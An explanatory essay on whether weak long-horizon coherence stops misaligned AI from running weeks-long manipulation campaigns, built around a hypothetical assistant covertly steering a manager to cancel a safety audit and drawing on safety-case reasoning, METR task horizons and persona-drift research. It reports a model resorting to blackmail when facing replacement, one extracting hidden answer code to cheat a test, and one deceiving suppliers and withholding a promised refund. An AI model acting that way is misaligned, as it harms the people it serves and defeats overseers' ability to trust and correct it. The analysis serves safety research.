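# Whether limits on long-horizon coherence stop AI from running manipulation campaigns that last weeks

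## The argument that current AI cannot sustain a long manipulation campaign

Large language models can change people's opinions in conversation, though many of the experiments that established this had each participant talk to a model only once. AI safety researchers also worry that a model could work on one person over many conversations, for weeks, towards something that person would refuse if she saw it plainly. One argument is that current models could not do this even if they tried, because they do not stay on course for that long. They lose track of earlier conversations, slip out of character, or change their approach for no good reason. How reassuring this is depends on the argument's assumptions.

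Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant. Over six weeks, one manager has thirty conversations with it of about twenty minutes each, or ten hours in total. Nearly all of this concerns her ordinary work, but the assistant is also trying to get her to cancel a safety audit she is responsible for, a goal nobody in the company gave it. Now and then it brings up the audit in ways that bypass her judgement instead of informing it.

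This is a manipulation campaign, meaning an attempt to bring one person to a chosen belief or act through many contacts, or separate conversations, over days or weeks, by means that bypass or exploit that person's judgement. For thirty contacts to form a campaign, the assistant must still be seeking the cancellation in week six, must still come across as the adviser she got used to in week one, and must build on what she said about the audit in between. If she objects, it has to change its approach and keep its aim. This is called coherence, which means keeping the same goal, identity and strategy over time while adapting the steps.

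### Persuasion, manipulation and the source of the plan

Not every attempt to change the manager's mind would be manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is rational when it relies on open goals, relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. So if the assistant told the manager openly that it thought the audit was a waste of money, and gave her figures she could check, it would be persuading her rationally, even if cancelling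 the audit turned out to be a mistake.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) uses a broader definition of manipulation, which includes bribes, threats and even rational argument when a model uses them to move employees towards outcomes that suit the model and harm the employee or the company. Under the narrower definition, a plain threat is coercion, not manipulation. The difference affects how to interpret evidence, because results from testing one kind of influence may not apply to another.

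A person could also direct the thirty conversations. For example, a colleague who dislikes the audit might use an AI system to manipulate the manager. He decides what she should end up doing, keeps notes on how each conversation went, and tells the model what to try next. In this kind of misuse, the human supplies the coherence, and the model has to do well only in the current conversation. A misaligned model, by contrast, pursues a goal that its developers and users do not want, and it has to plan the whole campaign itself, from the first contact to the thirtieth.

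Limits on long-horizon coherence offer reassurance only about a misaligned model. They give no protection against a scheming colleague who misuses one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes different defences for the two problems. It would handle misuse by keeping malicious actors away from dangerous capabilities, and misalignment by understanding the reasons for a system's actions and hardening the environment in which it acts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

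A manipulation campaign by a misaligned model does not fit neatly into the usual risk categories. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, lists influence and manipulation under malicious use and possible loss of control under malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Dassanayake and colleagues similarly complain that manipulation by AI has received attention as misuse, while autonomous manipulation has been neglected.

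Experiments also tend to resemble misuse. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal in both of the conditions where it talked to participants, and in one of them they also told it to use particular manipulative cues. Supplying the goal is fair when testing what a model could do if it tried, but supplying a six-week plan would not be, because a misaligned model would have to come up with the plan itself.

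### Inability as part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that deploying a given system in a given setting keeps risk acceptably low. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and compares them to reasons for thinking a diamond is safe from a robber. The robber may be an infant who could not steal it in any surroundings (inability), he may be in jail (control), or he may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). Alternatively, the head of a security service, whose judgement deserves trust, may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). An inability argument is the part of a safety case that claims a model could not do the harmful thing even if it tried.

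*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rest on inability because the methods for showing it are relatively well established, unlike those for other arguments. It also predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail as models become more capable and cross the relevant thresholds. Dassanayake and colleagues apply the same sequence to manipulation. They think developers could rely on inability for the systems of mid-2025, but would later have to show that their safeguards work, and finally that the model will not attempt manipulation at all.

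Dassanayake and colleagues distinguish direct and indirect arguments that a model is unable to do something. In a direct argument, evaluators put the model through the whole task, in conditions close to the real ones and with every encouragement to succeed, and show that it fails. Testing manipulation this way requires human participants. They sketch a test in which an employee does realistic work with an AI assistant that has a side objective, which it can reach only if the employee takes a particular action. The employee must not know about the side objective, and the action must have real enough consequences that the employee would hesitate. Dassanayake and colleagues report that, as of July 2025, nobody had tested leading models in this way. For the manager's case, evaluators would also have to follow each participant for six weeks.

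Direct tests over short spans do not support the claim that current AI is unable to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants in the AI conditions exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, and then faced choices with some real stakes. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour in these settings, although how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it did. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports success rates between 82.2% and 98.8% for six recent models that tried to reverse an attitude through dialogue. Those rates are hard to interpret because the report's definition of persuasion covers shifts in the opinions of other models as well as people. Even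 if they are heavily discounted, it would be hard to claim that current models cannot influence anyone in one sitting, so an inability argument has to rest on the length of the campaign.

An indirect argument shows that the model lacks some ability the task requires. Dassanayake and colleagues offer an initial list of three for manipulation.

Situational awareness is a system's understanding of itself and its environment. The assistant would need to know, for example, that the manager has the authority to cancel the audit and who else might object. At the time, the main test was the Situational Awareness Dataset, on which leading models showed only basic self-knowledge and had trouble with complex inferences. Dassanayake and colleagues also wanted tests of whether a model knows its own company's structure and its staff's access rights. Companies would have to build these tests in-house.

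Strategic planning covers forming a plan, changing it after a setback, and pursuing it across separate conversations even when no information passes between them. The evidence varied by domain. AI systems had beaten strong humans at poker and the video game StarCraft II, but general-purpose models still struggled with long-term planning and competing objectives. A model would also show weakness if its actions matched its stated plans poorly or if it failed to keep to a strategy over a long interaction.

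The remaining ability is theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, desires and emotions to others and predicting their behavior. The assistant would have to tell whether the manager's hesitation came from doubt about the audit or from fear of her superiors. Models often made mistakes about nested beliefs (what she thinks her director thinks) and subtle emotions. Dassanayake and colleagues call this ability essential for manipulation attacks, but that may be too strong. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) claims the opposite for persuasion in its title, and if persuasion doesn't require this ability, some manipulation may not either.

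Staying coherent for weeks depends mostly on strategic planning. The argument that current AI cannot sustain a long campaign is therefore an indirect inability argument that relies on one of the listed abilities. Dassanayake and colleagues consider indirect arguments generally weaker than direct ones because they also assume that the list covers every route by which a model might succeed. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. They give the example of a model with a sophisticated theory of mind and poor planning, which might still manipulate people effectively in short interactions.

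### How firmly researchers have stated it

Dassanayake and colleagues wrote that models at the time "probably lack the capability for sustained real-world manipulation campaigns". They made the remark in passing while discussing whether models are willing to manipulate. Their main evidence in that discussion was a simulated scenario in which Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model, resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it faced replacement. The remark about campaigns is based on evidence about the separate abilities and on the fact that no model had yet carried out a sophisticated manipulation attack in a real setting, not on any experiment with campaigns.

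In the same paper, Dassanayake and colleagues list working without fatigue or hesitation among the advantages that would let AI systems keep up manipulation over long periods. This is compatible with their judgement about current models, since a system that never tires can still fail to stick to a plan. But that judgement depends heavily on the state of models in July 2025. The researchers also thought that, without targeted defences, manipulation attacks on AI companies would probably succeed within the next few years.

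*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) makes the point about coherence more directly. Goal drift is a gradual departure from the objective a model was given, shown in its actions. The paper's introduction states that agents' inability to pursue goals steadfastly over long contexts currently mitigates the risks from deception and manipulation. It adds that agents resistant to drift would lose this limitation and might also be harder to correct. But the claim is part of the motivation for studying drift, and the paper's own results are in tension with it, because most of the newer models tested kept to their goal under ordinary pressure in a simulated trading task. The setting also differs from the manager's, since a model can read back over a long context, but thirty conversations over six weeks may leave no continuous record to read.

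Anthropic made a related claim about Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 risk report. It argued that the model had limits in reasoning without visible text and in carrying out complex long-term plans, and that together these made ambitious harmful action very difficult given the company's security and monitoring. This is weaker than claiming that the model is incapable of such action, because it also relies on the safeguards. Anthropic was also cautious about the planning limit. It described itself as being in a "gray zone" on the model's autonomy in AI research, where it was difficult to cleanly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and it expected with high probability that models in the near future could cross it.

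*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) summarises the August 2026 edition of the report as starting its chain of claims instead with one about hiding, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed this to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change is no evidence that models had learned to plan over weeks. The change does suggest that developers should be less confident than they were in early 2026 about any claim that models are unable to do something.

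### The argument as numbered premises

Stated in full, and applied to the manager, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A manipulation campaign needs coherence over weeks. To get the audit cancelled, the assistant must keep its goal, identity and strategy through thirty contacts in six weeks.
2. Current models measurably lack coherence over such a span.
3. Nothing else available to the model supplies the missing coherence.
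4. Therefore the campaign fails, even if the model tries.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but it applies only to campaigns and does not rule out manipulation within a single conversation.

Whether a campaign needs coherence (premise 1) depends largely on how long people stay persuaded after talking to an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the effect of an AI conversation fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points at follow-up. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. If influence fades like this, a persuasive conversation in the first week will have little effect by the sixth, so the AI has to keep talking to the person.

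This fading supports the premise only in part. It shows that the assistant must repeat itself, but repetition doesn't require a plan. An assistant that happened to lean against audits in every conversation would renew the effect just as regularly. Persuasive effects also don't always fade. In a 2024 experiment that Dassanayake and colleagues cite, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect persisted for two months, longer than the whole campaign against the manager.

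The campaign also ends in an act, so the influence has to last only until the person has done it. In the same 2026 study of expert persuaders, AI drew more real-money charitable donations than professional canvassers did in an experiment with 2,888 participants. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later, but by then the first donations had been made. Cancelling a safety audit is a bigger step than giving to charity, and the manager could reverse it the following week, so the premise is more plausible for her than for a donor. It is still an empirical claim, not a matter of definition.

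Studies are starting to last as long as the campaigns in question. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed participants for four weeks as each discussed one fixed topic with the same model, one of four, and it measured persuasion in every session. The dataset contains more than 30,000 conversational turns. A proper test of premise 1 would compare a group whose contacts follow a plan with a group that has the same number of contacts without one. If both groups were persuaded equally, coherence would be unnecessary, and the rest of the argument would not matter.

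Researchers can test the claim that models lack coherence (premise 2) without a human target, because it is about the models. They can measure how long a task a model can complete, whether it departs from a goal or a character over a long interaction, and whether it follows the same strategy in separate conversations. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives the premise general support. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), the report found that models are less reliable on projects with many steps and that AI agents cannot yet do the long-term planning needed to automate many jobs fully.

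In Anthropic's February report, none of 16 staff members surveyed thought that Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. They said the model still struggled, among other things, to manage week-long tasks with ordinary ambiguity and to revise its approach when new information came in. A manipulation campaign would require such revisions as the target responded. However, these judgements are about research and software work. One uncorrected error can ruin a week-long coding project, whereas a manager being manipulated by an AI assistant might forgive its occasional contradictions or not notice them.

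Premise 3, that nothing else supplies the coherence, is a negative claim about everything around the model and may be the hardest to establish. Describing the deployment provides some of the evidence: whether the assistant can read notes from earlier conversations, and whether the software around it keeps an agenda or starts tasks on a schedule. The rest has to come from experiments that add such aids and measure how much the model improves. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that tools, further training and scaffolding (software that structures a model's work) can raise a model's abilities after deployment, and they want pass marks on ability tests to leave a margin for this.

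The margin might have to be large. In an Anthropic test of how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up code, the model achieved a 427-fold improvement with a novel scaffold, more than twice what it achieved with the company's standard set-up. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tooling, rather than a fundamental limit of the model, was holding back some of its capability. The task did not involve manipulation, but a company that measured its assistant's coherence without memory or scaffolding, and then gave the manager a version with both, would have tested a different system from the one she talks to.

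## What measured task horizons imply for a campaign of several weeks

The best-known evidence on how long AI models can stay on course is the task horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% unless another rate is given). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. According to the paper, AI agents (models that act through tools) often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step. If that is right, a short horizon reflects poor coherence, and a model with a one-hour horizon should have little chance of sustaining a campaign through ten hours of conversation.

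The best models had task horizons of about an hour when METR began measuring them. Those horizons have since grown more than tenfold, so they may no longer support the premise that current models lack the coherence to run a campaign of several weeks.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts from a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check whether each result is correct. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks.

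To set a length for each task, METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI will have. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow person distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid participants extra for speed or success and counted an attempt as failed if it ran past eight hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses expert estimates instead.

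Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold that gives it tools and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and re-score them where necessary. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success at each task length, from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. It uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from eight to sixteen. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

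A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, when it put the model's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the 50% success rate therefore reflects which tasks the model can do, and only part reflects luck from one attempt to the next.

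### The latest figures

In METR's January 2026 table, the original GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data as of October, puts Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

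These last values are very uncertain. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy." To locate a horizon, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails, and the suite has few that are hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed humans on five of those. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks are as long as 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, and METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

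Cheating makes measured horizons more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

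It is unclear whether a safety case should count cheating as failure. Stealing an answer key is little evidence that a model could have written the program. But a manipulation campaign has no rules that the assistant must respect. If the assistant got the audit cancelled by a route its evaluators had not thought of, the audit would still be cancelled. A horizon that excludes every forbidden strategy could therefore understate what a misaligned model can achieve, although the 270-hour figure is no better as an estimate.

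METR has since changed its approach. It based its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a model-training competition and a dataset of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed on 20 November as a wider update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

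Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. He also reports that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, so any safety margin based on it would shrink quickly. If the claim refers to tasks that models complete 50% of the time, as METR's headline figures have, the 50% horizon would be about 40 hours. This figure is third-hand, so the calculations below treat it as a possibility.

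### Six weeks of contacts, ten hours of work

A 16-hour horizon can't be compared directly with a six-week campaign, because a horizon measures the time a skilled person would spend working on the task. The AI's running time is a different quantity, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also excludes nights, weekends and the days between conversations. The thirty contacts with the manager are spread over six weeks but contain only ten hours of conversation.

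Ten hours may not be the right figure either. A skilled human manipulator would need the full ten hours because the manager sets the pace of the conversation, and he would probably also prepare. An hour of thought before each contact would make the campaign a 40-hour task, and four weeks of full-time attention would make it a 160-hour task. But the assistant spends most of the ten hours on the manager's ordinary work and brings up the audit only now and then, so it may spend well under ten hours influencing her.

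A campaign of several weeks may also not be a single task. METR counts work as one long task only if it is hard to split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

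A campaign that adapts to the manager's objections resembles the debugging task, because what she said in week two determines what could work in week three. But if the assistant simply spoke against audits whenever the subject came up, the campaign would be thirty separate 20-minute tasks. Measured horizons would then give no reassurance, since even a model with a one-hour horizon should complete a 20-minute software task about three times in four. The horizon therefore bears on the inability argument only to the extent that a campaign needs its contacts to build on one another, which is the first premise.

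In METR's tests, the agent works through each task in a single run, but the assistant in the manager's case would have to resume after a gap of a day or more, possibly with no record of the last conversation. A long horizon does not show that a model can do this, so calendar time may be a separate obstacle that the horizon does not measure.

### Turning a horizon into a chance of success

A model's chance of completing a task longer or shorter than its horizon depends on how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Two simple curves for this decline give similar estimates near the horizon but very different ones far beyond it.

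Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simpler of them in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task, and found that this fitted METR's early data well. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If half of its attempts survive one horizon's worth of work, a quarter survive two and an eighth survive three. For a task of length t and a horizon of h, the chance of success is

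2^(−t/h)

If the chance of success halves with each horizon's length of work, a model with a one-hour horizon has about a 0.1% chance of completing a ten-hour campaign. With a 16-hour horizon, the chance is about 65%.

The alternative is the logistic curve that METR fits:

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The 50% and 80% horizons together determine k, which sets how steeply success falls around the 50% horizon. At the 80% horizon the formula must equal 0.8, so (t/h)^k must equal 0.25 and k = ln 4 / ln(h/t). The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview as 4 hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, h/t is 4 and k is 1. The curve simplifies to h/(h + t), which gives a ten-hour campaign a 16/26, or about 62%, chance of success.

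The table applies both curves to three lengths of campaign. The logistic figures use k = 1 throughout, although k could differ between models.

| 50% horizon | 10 hours (constant rate / logistic) | 40 hours | 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025) | 0.1% / 9% | under 0.1% / 2% | under 0.1% / 0.6% |
| 4.9 hours (Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025) | 24% / 33% | 0.3% / 11% | under 0.1% / 3% |
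| 16 hours (Mythos Preview, a lower bound) | 65% / 62% | 18% / 29% | 0.1% / 9% |
| 40 hours (the "work week" of November 2026) | 84% / 80% | 50% / 50% | 6% / 20% |

These percentages are illustrations based on software tasks, and nobody has measured how often a model completes a campaign. Once the horizon exceeds ten hours, the two curves give nearly the same chance of completing the ten-hour campaign, and that chance is too high to support much of an argument that models can't run one. The choice of curve matters much more for the 160-hour campaign. With a 16-hour horizon, the logistic curve gives a chance of completion roughly ninety times higher than the constant-rate curve does.

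Small changes to the inputs matter less than the choice of curve. If the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview were 3 hours instead of 4, k would be about 0.83, and the logistic estimates would be 60% for ten hours and 13% for 160. Uncertainty about the 50% horizon has a larger effect. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and across that range the constant-rate chance of completing a ten-hour task rises from 25% to 90%.

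### Which curve fits better

On the constant-rate curve, the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon, or just over 5 hours when the 50% horizon is 16 hours. Naam's figure of 4 hours is lower, so success seems to decline more gradually than a constant rate implies. The gap is small compared with the noise, though. If the true 50% horizon of Mythos Preview were 12.4 hours, the curve would pass through both points.

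There is some reason to suspect such an error. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January figures, noticed that recent 50% horizons had risen faster than the 80% horizons, although the two had previously moved together. One suggested that measurement noise had inflated the 50% values. If so, k is higher than it appears, and long campaigns are less likely to succeed than the logistic column indicates.

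OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a separate check, since it estimates how often coding agents complete the company's internal research tasks without help. In October, agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%. In March, the same calculation predicts about 5% for the longer tasks, but the reported rate was 13%. The two groups may contain different kinds of work, but in both months success declined more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts.

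GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours suggest that many failures depend on the kind of task. Under the constant-rate curve, failure is instead an accident that becomes more likely the longer a task runs. If a model reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails others, its average success rate can decline slowly with task length even though no individual task has a constant risk per minute, because the long tasks that suit the model keep the average up.

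A 60% success rate might mean that the assistant has a 60% chance with the manager, or that it would nearly always succeed with six managers in ten and nearly always fail with the other four. In the second case, evaluators who happened to recruit sceptical participants could conclude that the model was unable to run a campaign, when it was only unable to run one against sceptical people.

Low success rates matter more in a safety case than in ordinary use. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success, which is too low a standard for a reliable worker. He is right, but 50% is too high a threshold for a developer trying to show that an AI can't run a campaign. A campaign that works one time in a hundred is useless as a business tool but could still be unacceptable if thousands of employees use the assistant. With a 16-hour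 horizon, the chance of success falls to 1% at about 106 hours on the constant-rate curve. On the logistic curve with k = 1, it takes nearly 1,600 hours, far more than any plausible estimate for the manager's campaign.

### Whether software horizons carry over to people

A measure based on software tasks might overstate or understate how long a model can keep up a campaign against a person. Most of the direct evidence from messier work suggests that it overstates what models can do.

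Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores METR's tasks, which leaves less room for value judgements. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, and very few penalize mistakes. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

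Data from inside AI companies show that the difference can be large even within technical work. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The comparable METR figure for Mythos Preview is 4 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who have little background in each task. Naam notes that specialists might be as much as ten times faster.

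OpenAI's October figures allow a rough version of the campaign calculation without METR's suite. A logistic curve through the two success rates, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and k of about 0.66. It gives a chance of success of about 27% at ten hours. A constant-rate curve gives between 6% and 16%, depending on which group it is fitted to. These chances are much lower than METR's figures imply, but they are too high to conclude that the model could not succeed.

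The November update includes some of the work that models still do worst. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the same article, reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

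Manipulating the manager is that kind of work. The assistant would have to decide whether her complaint about the audit's cost was an opening or just a bad mood, without a test that would reveal a wrong guess. It is easy to verify whether she cancels the audit, but only once, at the end of six weeks. A developer who wanted to train a model on such outcomes would need a very large number of six-week campaigns. Unlike software, the manager also reacts. She may talk to a colleague between conversations or become suspicious because the subject keeps coming up.

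A campaign could be easier than a software task of the same length. The manager may overlook mistakes that would ruin a coding project. Most of what the assistant does is ordinary help, which current models do well and which gives her reasons to keep using it. Success rates also vary with the kind of task. In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. A campaign in which the assistant mostly waits for the right moment might be more like monitoring than writing code, although nobody has tested that comparison.

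The manager may tolerate poor-quality work, but if she realises even once that the assistant is steering her, she can report it, and the company can switch it off. Few of METR's tasks carry a penalty like that. A model that is careless about what it reveals could therefore fail early, however long its horizon is. That failure would come from poor concealment, so a safety case would need separate evidence that the model conceals poorly.

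Software horizons are weak evidence about campaigns. When the best models had horizons of about an hour, both curves made success in a ten-hour campaign unlikely, and developers could cite those measurements to argue that their models were unable to run one. With horizons of 16 hours or more, the same calculation suggests that a ten-hour campaign would probably succeed. A developer who still wants to argue inability has to show that manipulation is much harder for models than software work. The results on judgement-heavy work make that plausible but don't establish it.

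### A simulated business as a check outside software

Vending-Bench tests coherence more directly than METR's suite. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, introduced it in February 2025. A model runs a simulated vending machine over months of simulated time, ordering stock from suppliers by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is easy, but the model must keep making sensible ones over a run of more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

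The 2025 results, from models released in 2024 and early 2025, are out of date, but they are close to what the inability argument assumes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with an average net worth of about $2,200 over five runs. That was more than the $844 earned by the one person who tried the task, but its worst run lost money, ending at $476. Every model had runs that went off course. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops, from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

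Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these breakdowns and when the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, filled up. They concluded that memory limits were probably not the cause. If so, giving an assistant that runs a campaign more room for past conversations might not be enough to keep it on course.

In late 2025 Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, a harder version that covers a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the model. Claude Opus 4.5, again starting with $500, ended the year with an average of about $4,970. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,020. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn several times as much, but a model that repeatedly lost track of its business could hardly have made a profit of this size.

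Opus 4.6 was also pursuing a long-term goal through repeated dealings with others, and it used deception where that helped. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it gave suppliers false information and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. The customers and suppliers were simulated, however, and may have been easier to fool than a manager who knows her company. The model could also see from its bank balance each day how well it was doing, whereas the assistant would have to guess from the manager's replies alone whether she was any closer to cancelling the audit.

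## How models drift from a persona or a goal during long interactions

Researchers study persona drift and goal drift separately. Persona drift is a gradual departure from the character or manner a model was given, whereas goal drift is a change in the objective it pursues. The low bank balance at the end of a failed Vending-Bench run does not show whether the model drifted from its goal or only from its persona.

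Persona drift and goal drift would affect the campaign against the manager differently. Suppose the assistant starts out as a dry, careful adviser and has become gushing by week four, but is still trying to get the audit cancelled. Only its persona has drifted, and the manager may find the change odd or may like it. Suppose instead that it keeps its dry manner but now supports the audit because she keeps defending it. Its goal has drifted without her noticing. Losing the goal ends the campaign for certain, whereas a change of manner ends it only if it puts her off or makes her suspicious.

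### The Assistant Axis

The most detailed work on persona drift, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), examines the internals of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. While a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents what the model is processing. The researchers told each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions as each of them. For each character, they averaged the activations over the answers that stayed in character, which gave them a point for that character in the space of possible activations.

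In all three models, the direction along which the characters differed most ran from fantastical figures at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default character, the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be, lay close to the extreme of the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the role-played characters:

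v = a(default) − a(roles)

The product ⟨h, v⟩ gives the model's position on the axis when its activations are h. A high value means the model is close to its default assistant character. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to take on other identities, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. When they pushed the activations toward it, the models gave fewer harmful answers to users who asked them to play a harmful character.

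Lu and colleagues tested how the position changes in conversation, with another AI model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI itself. The models drifted slightly in coding and writing but stayed within the range of the assistant character. They moved a long way towards the other end in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The result held for all three models and for all three AI systems that played the user.

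The model's position depended mostly on what the user had just written, and much less on where the model had been before. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away from the assistant. Technical questions, edits and small well-defined tasks brought it back. In one conversation, a user had set Qwen up as a dealer in inside information. After several ordinary how-to questions, it returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

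By this account, the manager's assistant should be fairly stable, because most of what she asks of it is ordinary work. But if a campaign relied on personal rapport, and the assistant encouraged her to talk about her exhaustion or her fear of her director, the conversation would come to resemble the therapy-like ones, in which the models strayed furthest. An emotional approach may be the most promising way to influence her, but it is also the most likely to make a model stop acting like the adviser she knows.

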